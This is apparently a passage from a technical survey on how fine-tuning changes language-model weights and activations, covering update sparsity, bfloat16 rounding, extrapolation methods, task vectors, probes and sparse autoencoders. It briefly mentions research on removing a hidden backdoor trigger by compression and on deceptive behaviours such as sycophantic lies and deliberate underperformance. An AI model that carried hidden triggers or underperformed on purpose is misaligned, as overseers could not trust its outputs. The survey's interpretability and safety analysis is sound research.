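In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) counted the weights that training left unchanged, meaning those whose values before and after differed by at most 0.00001. Preference tuning or reinforcement learning left 68.5 to 96.0 per cent of the weights unchanged in the models in the paper's main comparison, while SFT left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. The figure for DPO was 81.4 per cent in the 8-billion-weight Tülu 3 model and 95.2 per cent in the 70-billion-weight one. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went through reinforcement learning directly from a base model, it was 86.0 per cent. An appendix reports a lower figure, 53.2 per cent, for a version of Mistral tuned on preferences without a separate SFT stage.

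The changed weights were spread evenly over nearly all the matrices, and the changes had ranks between 99.2 and 99.8 per cent of the maximum. A change can be zero in many entries and still have full rank, as in the earlier two-by-two example.

These ranks are weak evidence that the change used so many directions, because rounding alone can make a rank-1 change look nearly full-rank. The BitDelta plot for Vicuna is more informative because it shows how much of the change each direction accounts for, but Vicuna is an SFT model.

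Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether it is enough to train only the weights that change. They trained a model, noted which weights had changed, and then trained again from the same checkpoint with the same data and settings but all other weights frozen. With DPO, the average score on five tests was 40.3 after the first run and 41.9 after the second. With PRIME, a reinforcement learning method, the score on a set of mathematics problems was 69.8 after the first run and 72.2 after the second. Freezing most of the weights therefore did not lower either score, but the researchers could only identify which weights to freeze after completing a full training run.

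They also report that the two resulting models had 94.0 per cent identical weights with DPO and 90.5 per cent with PRIME. Much of this agreement follows from the design, because the second run froze the weights that the first had left unchanged. If 81.4 per cent were frozen, an estimate based on the released Tülu model, then about two thirds of the retrained weights were identical. All the weights agreed to within 0.0001, but this is a loose test, because most of the starting model's weights might also be that close to the tuned model's.

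The difference between reinforcement learning and SFT seems to depend largely on whether the model learns from its own text. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2 per cent of the weights unchanged, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7 per cent unchanged. Penalising drift from the starting model and limiting the size of updates made little difference, with 69.8 per cent of weights unchanged when both were used and 68.8 per cent without them. This fits the token measurements in *Sparse but Critical*, where SFT on written answers also changed far more predictions than reinforcement learning did.

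### How rounding hides small changes

The models in these counts store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the leading digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number, from about 0.00006 near 0.01 to about 0.0005 near 0.1. If training moves a weight of 0.01 by less than half the gap, about 0.00003, the stored value stays the same. A weight that is unchanged in a released file may therefore have moved during training, but by too little for the format to record.

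During training, most developers keep a second copy of the weights in float32, a 32-bit format with much finer steps than bfloat16. Suppose every update adds 0.000001 to a weight of about 0.01. The updates add up in the float32 copy, and after 31 of them the bfloat16 value moves to the next step. If a developer trains in bfloat16 alone, rounding erases each update and the weight never changes. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes this difference and notes that individual updates look sparse in bfloat16 with or without the float32 copy.

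*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compares float32 weights with their bfloat16 copies during reinforcement learning on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights. Each update changed more than 99.4 per cent of the float32 weights but less than 1 per cent of the bfloat16 copies. Many more bfloat16 weights will change over a whole run than in a single update. Still, these figures are a reason to doubt the view of Mukherjee and colleagues that most weights remain untouched throughout training. They counted 72 per cent of the weights in their PRIME run as never updated, but many of those may have received updates too small to register.

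A fixed tolerance of 0.00001 makes the problem worse for small weights. Below about 0.002, neighbouring bfloat16 values are less than 0.00001 apart, so a weight can move to the next value and still count as unchanged. An appendix to the same paper shows how much a stricter tolerance matters:

| Model and training | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
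| Tülu 3 70B, DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Eurus 7B, KTO (preference tuning) | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Math-Shepherd 7B, PPO (reinforcement learning) | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |

Zhu and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with one proportional to the size of the weight, which in effect tests whether the stored values are exactly equal. On a newer set of models, they found 36 to 92 per cent of the weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6 to 18.8 per cent after SFT. Reinforcement learning still left more weights unchanged than SFT, but the updates to several of the newer models were much less sparse than the earlier range would suggest. The two lowest figures for reinforcement learning, 36.3 and 38.4 per cent, are for versions of ProRL, which were trained for unusually long.

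Most of the sparsity disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate enough for updates to survive rounding. They also cite *RL's Razor*, a study from the same year in which most of the sparsity disappeared with float32 storage. The learning rate may therefore help explain the contrast with SFT. Mukherjee and colleagues used a rate of 0.0000005 for their own DPO and PRIME runs, while Liu, Sun and colleagues used a rate forty times as high to fine-tune Llama-2 on written answers. A fair comparison would need the same learning rate for both kinds of training.

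Zhu and colleagues think rounding only partly explains why so many weights appear unchanged. The common training software they examined adds up changes in float32, so a weight that training kept pushing in one direction would eventually move in bfloat16 too. They argue that reinforcement learning consistently makes its larger changes in certain parts of a matrix, and that rounding hides the smaller changes elsewhere. As evidence, they compared five RLVR models trained from the same checkpoint with different data and algorithms. For pairs of these models, they took one layer and divided the number of weights that had changed in both models by the number that had changed in at least one. The average ratio was between 0.55 and 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance.

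Some of this overlap could come from rounding. Small weights are stored in finer steps, so a small update is more likely to change them, and all five models started with the same small weights. Zhu and colleagues found that changes fell on small weights more often than expected by chance. They also rotated or reordered the matrices in two layers without altering what the model computes, and the overlap in those layers dropped to chance level. They consider this strong causal evidence that the structure of the pretrained matrices guides the changes. But rotating or reordering a matrix also changes which positions hold small weights, so the test doesn't distinguish their explanation from rounding.

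Their freezing experiment is harder to explain by rounding alone. During RLVR on a model with 1.5 billion weights, they updated only the small weights and those that contribute little to the strongest directions of their matrix, about 70 per cent of the total, and froze the rest. Training went almost as well as without freezing. It went clearly worse when they updated only the half of the weights that contribute most to those directions.

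### Four separate properties

A change can be small, sparse, low-rank or compressible, and having one of these properties says little about most of the others. Here are five possible changes to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix:

| Change | Norm | Entries changed | Rank | Needed to store it exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.001 to every entry | 4.1 | all | 1 | one number |
| Add or subtract 0.001 at random | 4.1 | all | almost certainly full | one number and all the signs |
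| Add normally distributed noise of typical size 0.001 | 4.1 | all | almost certainly full | every entry |
| Add such noise to the diagonal only | about 0.06 | 0.02% | 4,096 | 4,096 numbers |
| Add 100 to a single entry | 100 | one | 1 | one number and its position |

The first three changes have the same norm, but the first can be stored as a single number and the third can't be losslessly compressed at all. The last change has only one nonzero entry, and therefore rank one, yet it has by far the largest norm. A change with very low rank or very few nonzero entries always takes little storage, but so does the second change, which is dense and has full rank.

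The fine-tuned Llama-2 models come closest to the second case, because their differences are dense and spread over many directions, yet keeping only their signs and scales preserves most of the test scores. After reinforcement learning, the stored difference is often sparse and nearly full-rank, even though rank-1 adapters can do as well in such training. Compressibility also depends on which losses the researcher will accept. Reducing the difference to signs and scales kept most of Llama-2-7b's gain in truthfulness but less of its gain in mathematics. In experiments by Liu, Sun and colleagues, the same reduction removed most of what a model had learned about a hidden trigger.

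## Extrapolating and transferring the weight difference

Deleting or rounding parts of the weight difference Δθ shows how much of it a tuned model can do without. Researchers have also enlarged Δθ to see whether this improves the model further, and have added it to models that were not tuned this way. Both can work, but only under conditions that limit what the results show about the size of the change.

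### Going further in the same direction

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, introduced a method called ExPO. They noticed that if one averages the weights of an SFT model and a preference-tuned model, the result usually scores somewhere between the two. So they treated the preference-tuned model θ₁ as if it were itself such an average, of the SFT model θ₀ and a better model θ₂ that nobody has trained. Solving for θ₂ gives

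θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀),

where α sets how far to go beyond θ₁. If preference tuning moved a weight from 1.00 to 1.02 and α is 0.5, the new value is 1.02 + 0.5 · 0.02 = 1.03. The method applies the same α to every weight and needs no further training.

The argument for why this should help is a first-order approximation. Let Ω(θ) be a score for how well people like the answers of a model with weights θ. For a small step beyond θ₁,

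Ω(θ₁ + αΔθ) ≈ Ω(θ₁) + α ∇Ω(θ₁) · Δθ.

The last term is positive if the score was still rising in the direction of Δθ when training stopped. Zheng and colleagues think this is common, because preference tuning penalizes drift from the starting model and rewards the model only through noisy judgments of its text.

The approximation holds only near θ₁. Suppose the score along the line from θ₀ through θ₁ follows a parabola that peaks at 1.5 times the distance from θ₀ to θ₁. Then the score peaks at α = 0.5, returns to its θ₁ value at α = 1, and falls below that value for larger α. If extrapolation succeeds, we learn that training stopped short of the peak on this line, but not how much the model had learned by then.

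### Twelve preference-tuned models

Zheng and colleagues applied ExPO to twelve open models that other groups had tuned with DPO or RLHF and whose SFT checkpoints were public. For each model they tried values of α between 0.1 and 0.5 and kept the one whose answers scored highest with a separate reward model. They then ran MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2, which has a length-controlled win rate to correct for the GPT-4 judge's preference for long answers. These are five of the twelve:

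| Model | Win rate, length-controlled | Win rate, plain | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| tulu-2-dpo-70b | 21.2 → 25.7% | 15.4 → 23.0% | 7.79 → 8.03 |
| internlm2-20b | 24.9 → 27.2% | 36.1 → 46.2% | 8.13 → 8.26 |
| llama3-8b-iter | 36.0 → 37.8% | 29.2 → 32.7% | 8.08 → 8.45 |
| zephyr-7b-alpha | 10.0 → 13.6% | 6.7 → 10.6% | 6.85 → 6.87 |
| internlm2-1.8b | 4.0 → 4.3% | 3.8 → 5.2% | 5.17 → 5.26 |

All twelve models improved on all three measures, which is unlikely to be chance, although many of the gains are small. Seven of the twelve rose by less than 0.1 on MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions. The plain win rate of internlm2-20b rose by ten points, but its length-controlled win rate rose by little more than two, so most of the plain gain probably came from longer answers. For seven models the best α was 0.5, the largest value tried, so a larger value might have helped them more.

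The team also ran six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, moved by less than one point in every model, while TruthfulQA scores rose in all twelve. The MMLU result fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, because if preference tuning had changed much of what the models know, extending that change by up to half would probably have moved the scores more.

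Scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, were much less consistent, rising in six models and falling in six. With the same α of 0.3, zephyr-7b-alpha went from 14.0 to 28.3 per cent and llama3-8b-iter from 67.3 to 59.6. Extrapolation only enlarges an existing weight change, so it probably altered how Zephyr sets out its solutions rather than teaching it to calculate. That would also explain why extrapolation can hurt a model that already set out its solutions well.

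### Training on a fifth of the data

In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained one SFT model, zephyr-7b-sft, with DPO on different shares of UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 answer pairs judged by GPT-4. They extrapolated from each resulting model. The scores are length-controlled win rates, and the SFT model scored 8.7 per cent before DPO.

| Share of data | After DPO | After extrapolation | Best α |
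|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% | 25 |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% | 8 |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% | 2.5 |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% | 0.5 |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% | 0.3 |

The 2024 paper attracted attention for showing that a model trained on 20 per cent of the data and then extrapolated scored 21.3 per cent, compared with 17.3 per cent for a fully trained model. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2025), the revised version, makes the same claim in its abstract, but about a model trained for 20 per cent of the steps. Each run in the original experiment made a single pass through its data, so using a fifth of the data also meant training for about a fifth of the steps.

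The advantage shrinks to about one point in the fairer comparison, with full training plus extrapolation, which scored 20.2. The models trained on 10 and 40 per cent of the data stayed below 17.3 even after extrapolation, so the success at 20 per cent may be partly due to chance. On the plain win rate, which doesn't correct for length, all three models beat full training.

Extrapolation also had an advantage over plain DPO, because the team used 1,000 extra prompts and a reward model to pick α. To test how much this mattered, they trained the DPO models further on the same prompts with their preference labels. The 20 per cent model's reward score rose from 4.37 to 4.46 with this extra training and to 6.08 with extrapolation. The comparison is still biased towards ExPO, because α was chosen to maximize this same reward score.

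The row for 5 per cent is the most informative about measurement. DPO on so little data raised the win rate by only 0.4 points, too little for a user to notice. Moving the weights another 25 times as far in the same direction raised it by a further 5.6 points. The short run had therefore already moved the weights in a useful direction, although this could not have been predicted from its effect on the answers or, presumably, from the size of Δθ.

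### Where extrapolation fails

The same paper tried four other pairs of models, again with α between 0.1 and 0.5, and none of them benefited:

| From | Through | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base | Its instruct version (SFT) | Reward score fell |
| Mistral-Instruct v0.1 | Mistral-Instruct v0.2, from a different base | Model collapsed |
| OpenChat 3.5 (SFT) | A later OpenChat 3.5 from the same base | No benefit |
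| Gemma 7B chat | Gemma 1.1 7B chat, from the same base | No benefit |

The first pair matters most here, because it covers the step that turns a base model into one that answers requests. Zheng and colleagues suggest that SFT trains the model to imitate written answers rather than to satisfy human preference, so the preference score need not keep rising in that direction. SFT may also have already gone as far as was useful. One pair of models isn't enough to decide between these explanations, but ExPO's positive results concern preference tuning, not the whole change from base to chat.

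The other pairs fail for a different reason. In the last two, the second model was not trained from the first, or at least nobody outside the company knows that it was. Performance along the line between two separately trained models can peak before it reaches the second model, so continuing past that model makes performance worse, even if the second model is better than the first. If the two models have different base models, the line leaves the region of weights where the network works at all.

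Even where extrapolation helps, it also amplifies side effects, because α scales all of Δθ, including the unwanted changes from training. The preferred answers in UltraFeedback average 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277, so a model can learn that longer is better. After training on 40 per cent of the data, even a very small α made the answers much longer without a lasting gain in reward. The same happened when the team trained on 20 per cent of the data with a higher learning rate or for more passes.

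### Extrapolating SFT

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict the result for Mistral in *Extrapolation Merging*. They fine-tuned four base models on about 52,000 examples written by GPT-4, then extrapolated from each base model through each of two SFT checkpoints. The table shows the average score over five tests and the test whose score changed most. GaoKaoBench consists of questions from the Chinese university entrance exam.

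| Base model and checkpoint | After SFT | Extrapolated | Largest change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, first | 67.6 | 70.9 | GSM8K, +16.6 |
| Qwen2-7B, second | 68.1 | 69.0 | GSM8K, +3.6 |
| Qwen1.5-14B, first | 69.6 | 71.5 | GaoKaoBench, +12.8 |
| Qwen1.5-14B, second | 69.3 | 71.8 | GaoKaoBench, +9.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, first | 40.8 | 42.2 | HumanEval, +7.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, second | 41.6 | 42.1 | HumanEval, +3.7 |
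| Mistral Nemo, first | 48.6 | 48.8 | HumanEval, +2.4 |
| Mistral Nemo, second | 48.5 | 48.4 | GSM8K, −0.5 |

The five SFT scores in the last row average 48.53, so extrapolation made the model slightly worse. The paper prints the average as 45.53, which would make extrapolation look like a gain of almost three points.

Seven of the eight averages rose, but in most cases a single test accounts for the gain. Without GSM8K, the first Qwen2-7B checkpoint would show no improvement. The team also picked the best of several α values using the same tests that it reports, which makes the results look better than they would on new questions. The final step of their method, ExMe, averages the two extrapolated models with a mixing weight chosen in the same way, and adds another 0.3 to 0.7 points.

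Extrapolation also worsened some of the damage from SFT. Qwen2-7B scored 83.1 per cent on CMMLU, a Chinese counterpart to MMLU, before any tuning. SFT lowered the score to 80.7 in the first checkpoint, and extrapolation lowered it further to 79.9. The team blames the conversational style of the training data, which gives the model little practice with multiple-choice questions.

The two papers conflict less directly than they seem to. Zheng and colleagues scored conversational answers with a reward model and used Mistral's own instruct model, while *Extrapolation Merging* scored exam questions after a fairly light round of SFT. A model could easily improve on GSM8K while becoming less pleasant to talk to. The results suggest that extrapolating SFT can bring out an ability that the tuned model showed only some of the time, but not that it makes the model a better assistant.

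### Predicting the rest of a reinforcement learning run

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, trained three Qwen models on competition mathematics with GRPO and saved the weights after each of the 500 steps. While ExPO draws its line through two checkpoints, their method, RELEX, uses only the checkpoints from the first 75 or 100 steps. For each weight matrix, it finds the one direction that best describes how the matrix has moved over those steps, measures how far each checkpoint has moved along it, fits a straight line to those distances and extends the line to step 500.

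Wei and colleagues call the path "rank-1", referring to the sequence of checkpoints, with each checkpoint treated as one long list of numbers. If every step adds a matrix with rows (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) to the weights, the path has rank 1 because its direction never changes, but the weight difference has matrix rank 2 throughout. This finding is therefore compatible with the nearly full matrix ranks that Mukherjee and colleagues measured after reinforcement learning.

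The scores on MATH, in per cent, were:

| Model | Base | RLVR, all 500 steps | ExPO | RELEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2 | 71.5 | 67.7 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 64.0 | 85.5 | 82.7 | 85.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 73.9 | 88.5 | 85.5 | 87.4 |

RELEX used 15 per cent of the training steps for the two smaller models and 20 per cent for the largest. On five harder competitions, its average score was slightly higher than that of full training for the smaller models and slightly lower for the largest.

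Most of the improvement, however, came from the real training. When RELEX extended the first 75 steps only to step 100, the 1.5B model already scored 67.8 and the 4B model 79.6. Continuing the line to step 500 added the last four to six points. The number of observed steps also matters, in ways that are hard to predict. Of the four windows tested, 75 steps gave the two smaller models their best results at step 500. Observing more steps did not always improve the prediction, and with 125 steps the 4B model reached only 83.7.

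Much longer extrapolations were unreliable. Extrapolating from 125 observed steps to step 1,000 still gave scores of 71.6 for the 1.5B model and 85.6 for the 8B model. But when only 50 steps were observed, the 8B model's score at step 1,000 was 22.7, far below that of the untuned base model.

### The right score from the wrong weights

For the 1.5B model, Wei and colleagues also compared the predicted change in the weights with the actual change. At step 100, the two had a cosine similarity of 0.72, and the predicted change was 1.26 times as long as the actual one. By step 500, the similarity had fallen to 0.35, and the predicted change was 2.70 times as long. RELEX predicted the finished model's accuracy almost exactly, even though its predicted weights were badly wrong.

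A random walk would produce similar numbers. Suppose the weights took 500 random steps of equal size. In a space with millions of dimensions, random steps are almost perpendicular to one another, so by Pythagoras the distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. The position after 75 steps would then have a cosine similarity of √(75/500), or 0.39, with the position after 500. A straight line from the start through the position at step 75, continued at the same speed to step 500, would end 500/75 · √(75/500), or about 2.6, times as far from the start as the walk itself. With RELEX's own fitting procedure instead of this line, the random walk gives a cosine similarity of 0.35 and a distance ratio of about 2.5, very close to what the team measured.

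For the same reason, the straightness of the path is weaker evidence than it looks. Wei and colleagues report that a straight line fits the movement along the main direction with an R² above 0.98 for most matrices, where 1 would be a perfect fit. For the random path, the R² would be about 0.96. In the one matrix for which they show details, the main direction accounts for 81.4 per cent of the movement in the five strongest directions, compared with the roughly 84 per cent it would account for in the random path.

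The training run can't have been only a random walk, because random steps would not raise accuracy by 23 points. A path that turns steadily could also give similar figures. But much of the distance the weights covered may have been noise that neither helped nor harmed the model. Wei and colleagues also think that part of the movement is noise, and that RELEX does well because it keeps only the main direction. If they are right, the norm of Δθ after reinforcement learning reflects both how long the run lasted and how much the model learned.

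### Adding the difference to another model

If Δθ is a direction that improves one model, it might improve a related model too. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) called the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its pretrained original a task vector, and showed that adding or subtracting such vectors changes behaviour in predictable ways. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic text and subtracted the resulting difference from the original weights. This reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent, with little loss of fluency. Subtracting a random vector of the same size left the share at 4.8 per cent, so the effect came from the direction of the change, not its size.

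Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, applied the idea to instruction tuning. They took a version of Llama-2 that had gone through further pretraining on Chinese text and added the difference between Llama-2's chat model and its base model:

θ = θ_Chinese + (θ_chat − θ_base).

If a weight is 1.00 in the base model, 1.02 in the chat model and 0.95 in the Chinese model, its new value is 0.95 + (1.02 − 1.00) = 0.97. Without any instruction tuning in Chinese, the combined model followed Chinese instructions better, gave fewer toxic answers and could hold a conversation over several turns.

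Developers who update a base model normally have to repeat the whole tuning process, which takes data and computing power. *ParamΔ for Direct Mixing* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead adds the weight difference from tuning the old version to the new base model. With the 70-billion-weight models, Cao and colleagues added the difference between Llama 3 Instruct and Llama 3 to the Llama 3.1 base model. The result reached about 95 per cent of the average score of Llama 3.1 Instruct, which Meta had tuned in the usual way. Like the 90 per cent target for intrinsic dimension, this figure is a share of the total score rather than of the improvement over the base model, so the share of tuning's gain that carried over is smaller.

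*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) studied the same operation and found that the transferred model often performed about as well as one that had been tuned directly. Transfer was most effective when the two base models were linearly connected, meaning that performance stays good at every point on the straight line between their weights. The paper recommends starting further fine-tuning from the transferred model to reduce training costs.

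Shared ancestry matters because a weight's effect depends on its place in the network. If two models have their units in a different order, as in the earlier example of swapped units, a tuning difference from one would change the wrong units in the other. When one base model is made by training the other further, the units largely keep their roles, so the difference still applies.

### Does an easy transfer mean that little was learned?

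The published version of the ExPO paper starts from the premise that preference tuning makes small changes to the weights and adds no new knowledge. The success of extrapolation is compatible with this premise but doesn't test it. The first-order argument applies to any training that stops while the score is still rising, whatever the model is learning, so it would also hold for a model halfway through training on medical texts. To support the premise, one would have to show that training meant to add knowledge can't be extrapolated in the same way, and none of these papers includes such a test.

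Transfer is better evidence about where a model's knowledge comes from. The Chat Vector model could hold a conversation in Chinese, although the added weight difference came from a chat model tuned mainly in English. Its knowledge of Chinese must have come largely from pretraining on Chinese text, and its tendency to answer requests largely from the added difference. The two abilities could be learned separately and combined by addition, much as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict.

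The added weight difference may contain knowledge as well as style. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject also produces a difference that can be added to a related model, and proxy-tuning transferred the effect of training on program code. To test this directly, researchers could fine-tune a model on facts that appear only in the tuning data, add the weight difference to a new base model and ask it about those facts. High average scores on general tests can't replace such a test, because the new base model can already answer most of the questions.

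The 95 per cent reflects how similar the two base models are as well as the nature of the tuning. If Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 had identical weights, ParamΔ would reproduce the chat model perfectly, however large and complicated the tuning was. Transfer between unrelated models would be stronger evidence that tuning is simple, but adding weights can't achieve it. Methods that combine predictions can, and the byte-level version of proxy-tuning carried the effect of tuning from OLMo 2 to Llama 3.1. Tuning has similar effects on the text these two model families produce, though the weights responsible may have little in common.

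## Comparing activations directly

Researchers can also give the base model and the chat model the same text and compare their activations. This avoids one weakness of comparing weights, because changes that cancel out, such as the swap of two units described earlier, leave each layer's output unchanged. Close agreement between the activations is stronger evidence of similarity in some comparisons than in others.

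### Cosine similarity by layer

The simplest comparison takes the two models' vectors for the same token at the same layer and computes their cosine similarity,

cos(h_base, h_chat) = h_base · h_chat / (‖h_base‖ ‖h_chat‖).

Averaging cosine similarity over many tokens gives one number per layer. Cosine similarity ignores length, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1. It therefore misses differences in activation size, such as the one Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) reported in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They observed larger activations in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B than in its base model while training a crosscoder, a joint dictionary for both models.

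Two activations can also have a high cosine similarity but differ in a small component that determines the answer. Suppose both have a norm of 10 and differ only along one direction that promotes refusal, where the component is −1 in the base model and +1 in the chat model. The other components contribute 99 to the squared norm, so the cosine similarity is (99 − 1)/100, or 0.98. If later layers multiply the refusal component by 5 to get the logit of "Sorry", that logit is 10 higher in the chat model, and the odds of "Sorry" are about 22,000 times as high.

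High similarity also occurs between models that don't share a base. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, found that small and large language models learn highly similar representation spaces. They first had to fit a map between the models' activations, whereas a chat model starts with its base model's coordinates. If a chat model can be compared with its base without such a map, tuning has kept those coordinates. Similar content alone could come from both models learning the same language.

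### Testing one model's probe on the other

A narrower comparison asks whether a particular piece of information lies along the same direction in both models. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, did this for truth. They gave Llama 3.1 8B true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and averaged the activations at the last token separately for each kind. The truthfulness direction is the difference between the two averages:

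t = mean(h | true) − mean(h | false).

A probe then classifies a new statement by how far its activation extends along t. Du and colleagues built each probe from five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for the base model and the finished chat model, Instruct.

| Test statements | Base probe on base | Instruct probe on Instruct | Base probe on Instruct |
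|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish vocabulary | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors' countries | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Classes of animals | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| Scientific facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

The base model's probe worked about as well on the chat model as the chat model's own probe, and better on three of the six sets. Results for the SFT model and for Mistral were similar. But successful transfer can hide a change in the activations, as the first row shows. The base probe classified 81.1 per cent of the city statements correctly from the base model's activations and 95.9 per cent from the chat model's. Tuning seems to have kept the direction and separated true from false more clearly along it, at least for these statements.

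A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so Du and colleagues also added the direction to the activations, or subtracted it, to switch the model's answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE". On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete reversal, the base model's direction scored between 0.66 and 0.90 in the chat model, and the chat model's own direction scored between 0.62 and 0.88. The two models therefore encode the truth of such statements similarly and use it similarly when they answer.

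These statements are all short and factual. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) considers a wider range of falsehoods, including sycophantic lies, lies told in role play and deliberate underperformance. It proposes that some truth directions apply across all domains and others to only one, and that tuning reorganizes their geometry. If so, the stability that Du and colleagues found may hold for simple factual statements but not for the kinds of dishonesty that worry developers most.

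Du and colleagues found the opposite for refusal. They computed a refusal direction in each model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and the base model's direction had a "very low" cosine similarity with those of the SFT and chat models. This comparison is less even than the one for truth. For each model, they selected the token position where the direction worked best, which was fourth from the end of the prompt in the base model, second from the end in the SFT model and last in the chat model. They also used different prompt templates for the models. These choices, rather than tuning, may explain some of the dissimilarity.

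### Where the models retrieve facts

Du and colleagues also asked whether tuning changes where a model retrieves a fact. They ran a model on a true statement and stored its activations. Then they ran it on a false statement that differed only in its subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". During this second run, they replaced one activation with the stored one and measured how much this shifted the answer towards "TRUE". Repeating this for every layer and token shows where the replacement affects the answer.

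For seven sets of statements, the maps of the Llama base and chat models had correlations between 0.980 and 0.998. Du and colleagues conclude that tuning has little influence on where models store knowledge. But much of the pattern in the maps follows from the experiment's design, which makes the correlations less impressive. The two statements in each pair are identical up to the city, so replacing an activation before the city changes nothing, and in the final layer only the last token affects the answer. Any model that answers correctly has to carry information from the city to the last token, so even unrelated models would produce maps with much in common. Du and colleagues also set all values in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps.

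Two maps can be highly correlated and still differ a lot at one position. For statements of the form "x is smaller than y", the correlation between the two maps was 0.98, but at one position they differed by half of the full scale.

Activations from the base model almost always worked when substituted into the tuned model, but activations from the tuned model often failed in the base model. Du and colleagues infer that the tuned model can still use the old representations of facts and has also developed new ones. Cosine similarity could not have shown this asymmetry, because it is the same in both directions.

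### A dictionary trained on the base model

Probes require a researcher to choose a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions from the activations themselves. It computes a strength f_j(h) for each latent j and rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of the latents' directions d_j:

ĥ = b + Σ f_j(h) · d_j.

Here b is a constant vector. Training reduces the gap between h and ĥ and penalizes large strengths, so that only a few latents are active for any token. Ideally, each latent represents one recognizable concept. If a dictionary trained on the base model's activations also reconstructs the chat model's, the two models must largely use the same directions.

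Du and colleagues cite earlier work from 2024 that found such a transfer. The researchers trained one autoencoder on Mistral-7B and another on its instruct version, each with about 131,000 latents, using activations from a middle layer on web text. They then replaced the real activation with the reconstruction, ran the rest of the model and measured the loss, which is the average error in predicting the next token, in nats.

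| Autoencoder from | Applied to | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 68.1% | 1.51 | 1.63 |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 52.6% | 1.51 | 1.79 |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 69.2% | 1.70 | 1.78 |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 60.9% | 1.70 | 1.80 |

In the chat model, the base dictionary raised the loss by 0.10 and the chat model's own dictionary by 0.08. The usual summary is the share of the loss "recovered" compared with setting the activation to zero, which was 98.85 per cent for the base dictionary and 99.01 for the chat model's own. But zeroing the activation at this layer gives a loss of 10.37, the same as guessing at random among Mistral's 32,000 tokens, so almost any sensible reconstruction scores well on this measure. The variance explained separates the dictionaries better, with the base dictionary losing about 8 points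 in the chat model even though it used more latents. Even a model's own dictionary left almost a third of the variance unexplained, and some of what tuning changed could be in that part.

The test also used web text, where a chat model has no request to answer. On the chat model's own replies to about 50 requests, the loss was 0.16 without any substitution, 0.46 with the chat model's dictionary and 0.49 with the base model's. The dictionaries were again almost equal, but both roughly tripled the loss, so neither described the model well on the kind of text that tuning is for.

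Fewer than 1 per cent of tokens, mainly the start-of-text marker and some line breaks, have extremely large activations that the other model's dictionary could not reconstruct. The table omits these tokens. With them included, the base dictionary explained only 32.2 per cent of the variance in the chat model's activations. Training it on another 5 million tokens from the chat model raised this to 65.4 per cent, compared with the 800 million tokens used for the original training.

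The other exception was a whole model, the first version of Gemma 2B. Transfer worked for the small Qwen1.5-0.5B but failed for Gemma, which had an unusually large difference between its base and chat weights. For this pair, comparing the weights and comparing the activations led to the same conclusion.

### Traces on unrelated text

Subtracting a base model's activations from those of its fine-tuned version can reveal what the model was tuned on, even when both are processing unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. Most had learned a set of false facts, for example about baking cakes. Others had learned to give risky financial advice, hide a word in a guessing game or express a love of cats.

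For each of the first five token positions, the researchers averaged the difference between the tuned and the original model's activations over 10,000 ordinary web texts:

δ̄_j = mean(h_tuned,j − h_original,j).

To interpret this vector, they inserted it into a prompt that makes a model name whatever an activation represents. The model with a preference for cats had been trained only on sequences of numbers, yet its vector produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When they added the vector to the tuned model's activations while it answered everyday requests, its answers became more like the training data.

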